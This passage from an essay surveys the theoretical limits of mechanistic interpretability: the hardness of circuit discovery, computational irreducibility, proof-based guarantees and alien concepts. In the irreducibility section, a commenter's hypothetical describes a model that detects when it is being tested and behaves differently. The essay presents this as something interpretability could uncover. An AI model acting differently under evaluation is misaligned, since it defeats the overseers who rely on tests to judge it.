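The third step is true of the expert systems that people built, but the argument needs it to be true of every possible set of readable rules. Those systems contained only the rules that specialists could put into words. A network's weights and arithmetic are also explicit rules, and they perform exactly as well as the network. Each step is readable, but the whole is far too long to follow. Cheng would have to show that no reorganisation could make it readable, and the history of expert systems cannot show that. He accepts that partial explanations are valuable.

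### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the problem of finding a circuit are NP-hard or worse for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of successive layers of neurons. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

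One of the intractable problems is finding a smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output. Fifty neurons form about 10^15 subsets, and each additional neuron doubles the number. A method need not try every subset, but no known method is fast on every network. The problem remains hard even when the network has only a few layers, and generally also when an approximate answer is acceptable. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* reports that basic circuit-finding queries are "infeasibly demanding to answer even approximately".

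Some more modest questions remain tractable. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that works but would fail without a particular neuron.

1. Put the neurons in any order and remove them one at a time until the output changes.
2. Put back the neuron removed last. The remaining circuit gives the original output, and removing that neuron would change it.

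The procedure takes at most 1,000 runs for 1,000 neurons. A researcher could reduce this to about ten by repeatedly halving the range in which the output changes. But the result may include hundreds of neurons that do nothing, because the procedure confirms the need for only one neuron in it.

These worst-case hardness results imply that no method is fast on every network, if the usual belief about NP-hard problems is correct. They do not show how hard trained networks are to analyze. Companies routinely solve NP-hard scheduling problems because the cases that come up are easier than the worst ones. Trained networks may be similar, but no theorem shows that they are. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 does not settle whether they are, because its discoverers found a circuit without proving that no smaller one would do.

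In practice, researchers can require less of an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require a circuit to be minimal, because finding minimal circuits is intractable. More circuits then qualify for the same network, which adds to the problem of rival explanations.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, relate their results to a debate in cognitive science over whether to start from the mechanism or the function. A system-level account, which starts from the function, can also require a long search. Eight states have 256 subsets but 4,140 possible groupings, so finding the best coarse-graining by trying them all is even slower than finding the best circuit that way.

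A fixed recipe, such as the one for the Jacobian lens, takes little computation because it skips the search for the best possible description, though it may miss that description as a result. Mechanistic researchers can also use fixed recipes, for example by ranking attention heads by their direct effects, so the advantage comes from the fixed recipe and not from describing the whole system.

### Behaviour that only a run reveals

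The next argument starts from computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its future state without effectively going through all the intermediate steps. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. Ecosystems often seem to allow no such shortcut.

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park argues that advanced AI systems acting in complex environments will plausibly be irreducible too. The most efficient way to learn what such a system does in an environment would then be to run it there, and studying its circuits would be no shortcut. He compares circuit research to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from the bottom up, and blames irreducibility for its failure. Commenters replied that bad management and excessive ambition could explain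 the failure just as well. They also noted that researchers can read and change every value in an artificial network, which neuroscientists cannot do in a brain.

Nobody has proved that large networks are irreducible. Even if they are, irreducibility only excludes a shortcut to the complete state, and there may still be shortcuts to particular facts about it. For example, one five-cell pattern in the Game of Life keeps changing for 1,103 steps, and the only known way to find its exact state after 500 steps is to simulate them. But life can spread by at most one cell per step, so every cell more than 500 cells from the original pattern must still be dead, which is an exact prediction that needs no simulation.

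It also doesn't rule out approximate regularities. One commenter's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Nobody can predict its next move without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it works could predict that it would win. Another commenter points out that we predict people quite well from their goals and habits.

Park accepts much of this. He thinks coarse-grained models are the only realistic way to predict how a complex system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, but he expects their predictions to be narrow. Biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but they can infer little else about an animal from that explanation. More often, a coarse-grained model predicts only whether a quantity will increase or decrease.

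A system-level account has an advantage here. If a few variables for the whole system make the details unnecessary for predicting some of its behaviour, as pressure does for a gas, they provide the kind of shortcut that irreducibility allows. However, researchers have to find these variables, and these may not predict the behaviour people care about. A circuit can also provide a shortcut, as the one for modular addition does.

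Irreducibility also does not prevent explanation after the fact. Beckage and colleagues, ecologists whom Park cites, say that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight without becoming better at predicting it. Hindsight is especially useful with a language model, because researchers can repeat a run exactly and intervene at any step. They might fully explain an answer even if nobody could have predicted it faster than the model produced it.

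Hindsight is less useful to people who want to know whether a system is dangerous before they deploy it. One commenter imagines researchers finding a computation that checks whether the system is being tested, and showing that the system's behaviour changes when they alter the result of that check. The researchers could then predict something important without predicting every action. Park answers that the assumptions behind such a prediction may not hold in an unknown environment. As another commenter replies, this is true of every science apart from fundamental physics. Predictions about new conditions work well in chemistry and badly in ecology, and it is too early to say which of the two fields interpretability will resemble.

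### Explanations as proofs

Even a prediction that is usually right can fail. In 2024, Gross and colleagues tried to obtain guarantees by turning explanations of a small transformer into compact proofs of its accuracy. Shorter proofs of this kind tend to give looser bounds, meaning that the accuracy they guarantee is further from the true accuracy.

Suppose a transformer has to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. But a researcher might discover that an attention head attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. She could then check how much more strongly the head attends to one number than the other for each of the 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs. By combining the worst cases, she could derive a lower bound on accuracy that covers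 every input, with 4,096 times fewer checks. The bound may be well below the true accuracy, though, because the worst cases need not occur together.

The main obstacle is unstructured error, the part of the network's calculation that the explanation leaves out and that has no evident pattern. Suppose the explained mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over its closest rival, and 100 leftover terms each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1, so the model will almost always be right. But a proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for all 100 lowering the lead, by a total of 10. Because 10 is more than the lead of 5, the proof can't guarantee that the model gives the right answer.

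The researcher could improve the bound by calculating the leftover terms together for particular inputs. That makes the proof longer, and if she does it for every input, she is back to running the model 16.8 million times. She could describe any pattern in the errors and include it in the explanation, but if they have no pattern, the compression argument applies and no short description exists.

Later work aims at more limited guarantees. Researchers may find a different circuit if they change the examples used to search for it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that certifies that the circuit will stay the same if the change to the dataset is within a given bound. The paper also describes concurrent work by Hadad and colleagues, which certifies that a fixed circuit remains faithful to the model under small changes to the input. Neither method proves that the whole model is accurate.

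Whether this limit matters depends on what an explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may need less precision than someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system. System-level accounts have the same problem. Experiments can show how often a swap in the J-space changes the answer, but proving that it always will would require bounding the effect of everything outside the J-space.

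### Concepts beyond human understanding

All these arguments depend on the assumption that people could understand a short enough explanation if they had one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also question this assumption. They call a concept alien if a model uses it in its computation but nobody can translate it into terms people understand. If models depend heavily on alien concepts, interpretability may fail however much time and computing power researchers have.

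The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, in its strong form, is the conjecture that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". Gauderis and colleagues rely on the weak form, which covers only most of that intelligence's important behaviour. Neither form requires people to understand a model quickly or without good explanations, external memory and other tools. The idea resembles universality in computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. People might likewise be universal explainers.

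Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the conjecture as something the field needs, but do not argue that it is true. They say that convincing evidence against the weak form should make researchers reconsider their work. The conjecture is not yet precise enough to test, because nobody has defined the complexity class or said how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. Successes with toy networks provide little support for it, because people already understood the arithmetic those networks learned.

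The conjecture is compatible with the other limits. A long explanation would not refute it, because a person with unlimited time could read an explanation of any length. It is also consistent with the hardness results, which are about how hard explanations are to find. Someone could consistently believe that every large model has an explanation people could understand, and that nobody will ever find most of these explanations.

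System-level accounts avoid the problem of alien concepts only if they are not meant to describe what a network represents. We can understand the learning coefficient, for example, without understanding any of the network's concepts. The J-space account is meant to describe what a model is thinking about, but its labels are words, so it has no label for a concept that people cannot put into words. If such a concept exists, the lens might show it as a puzzling mixture of familiar words, or the concept might remain in the much larger part of the model's activity that the lens does not label.
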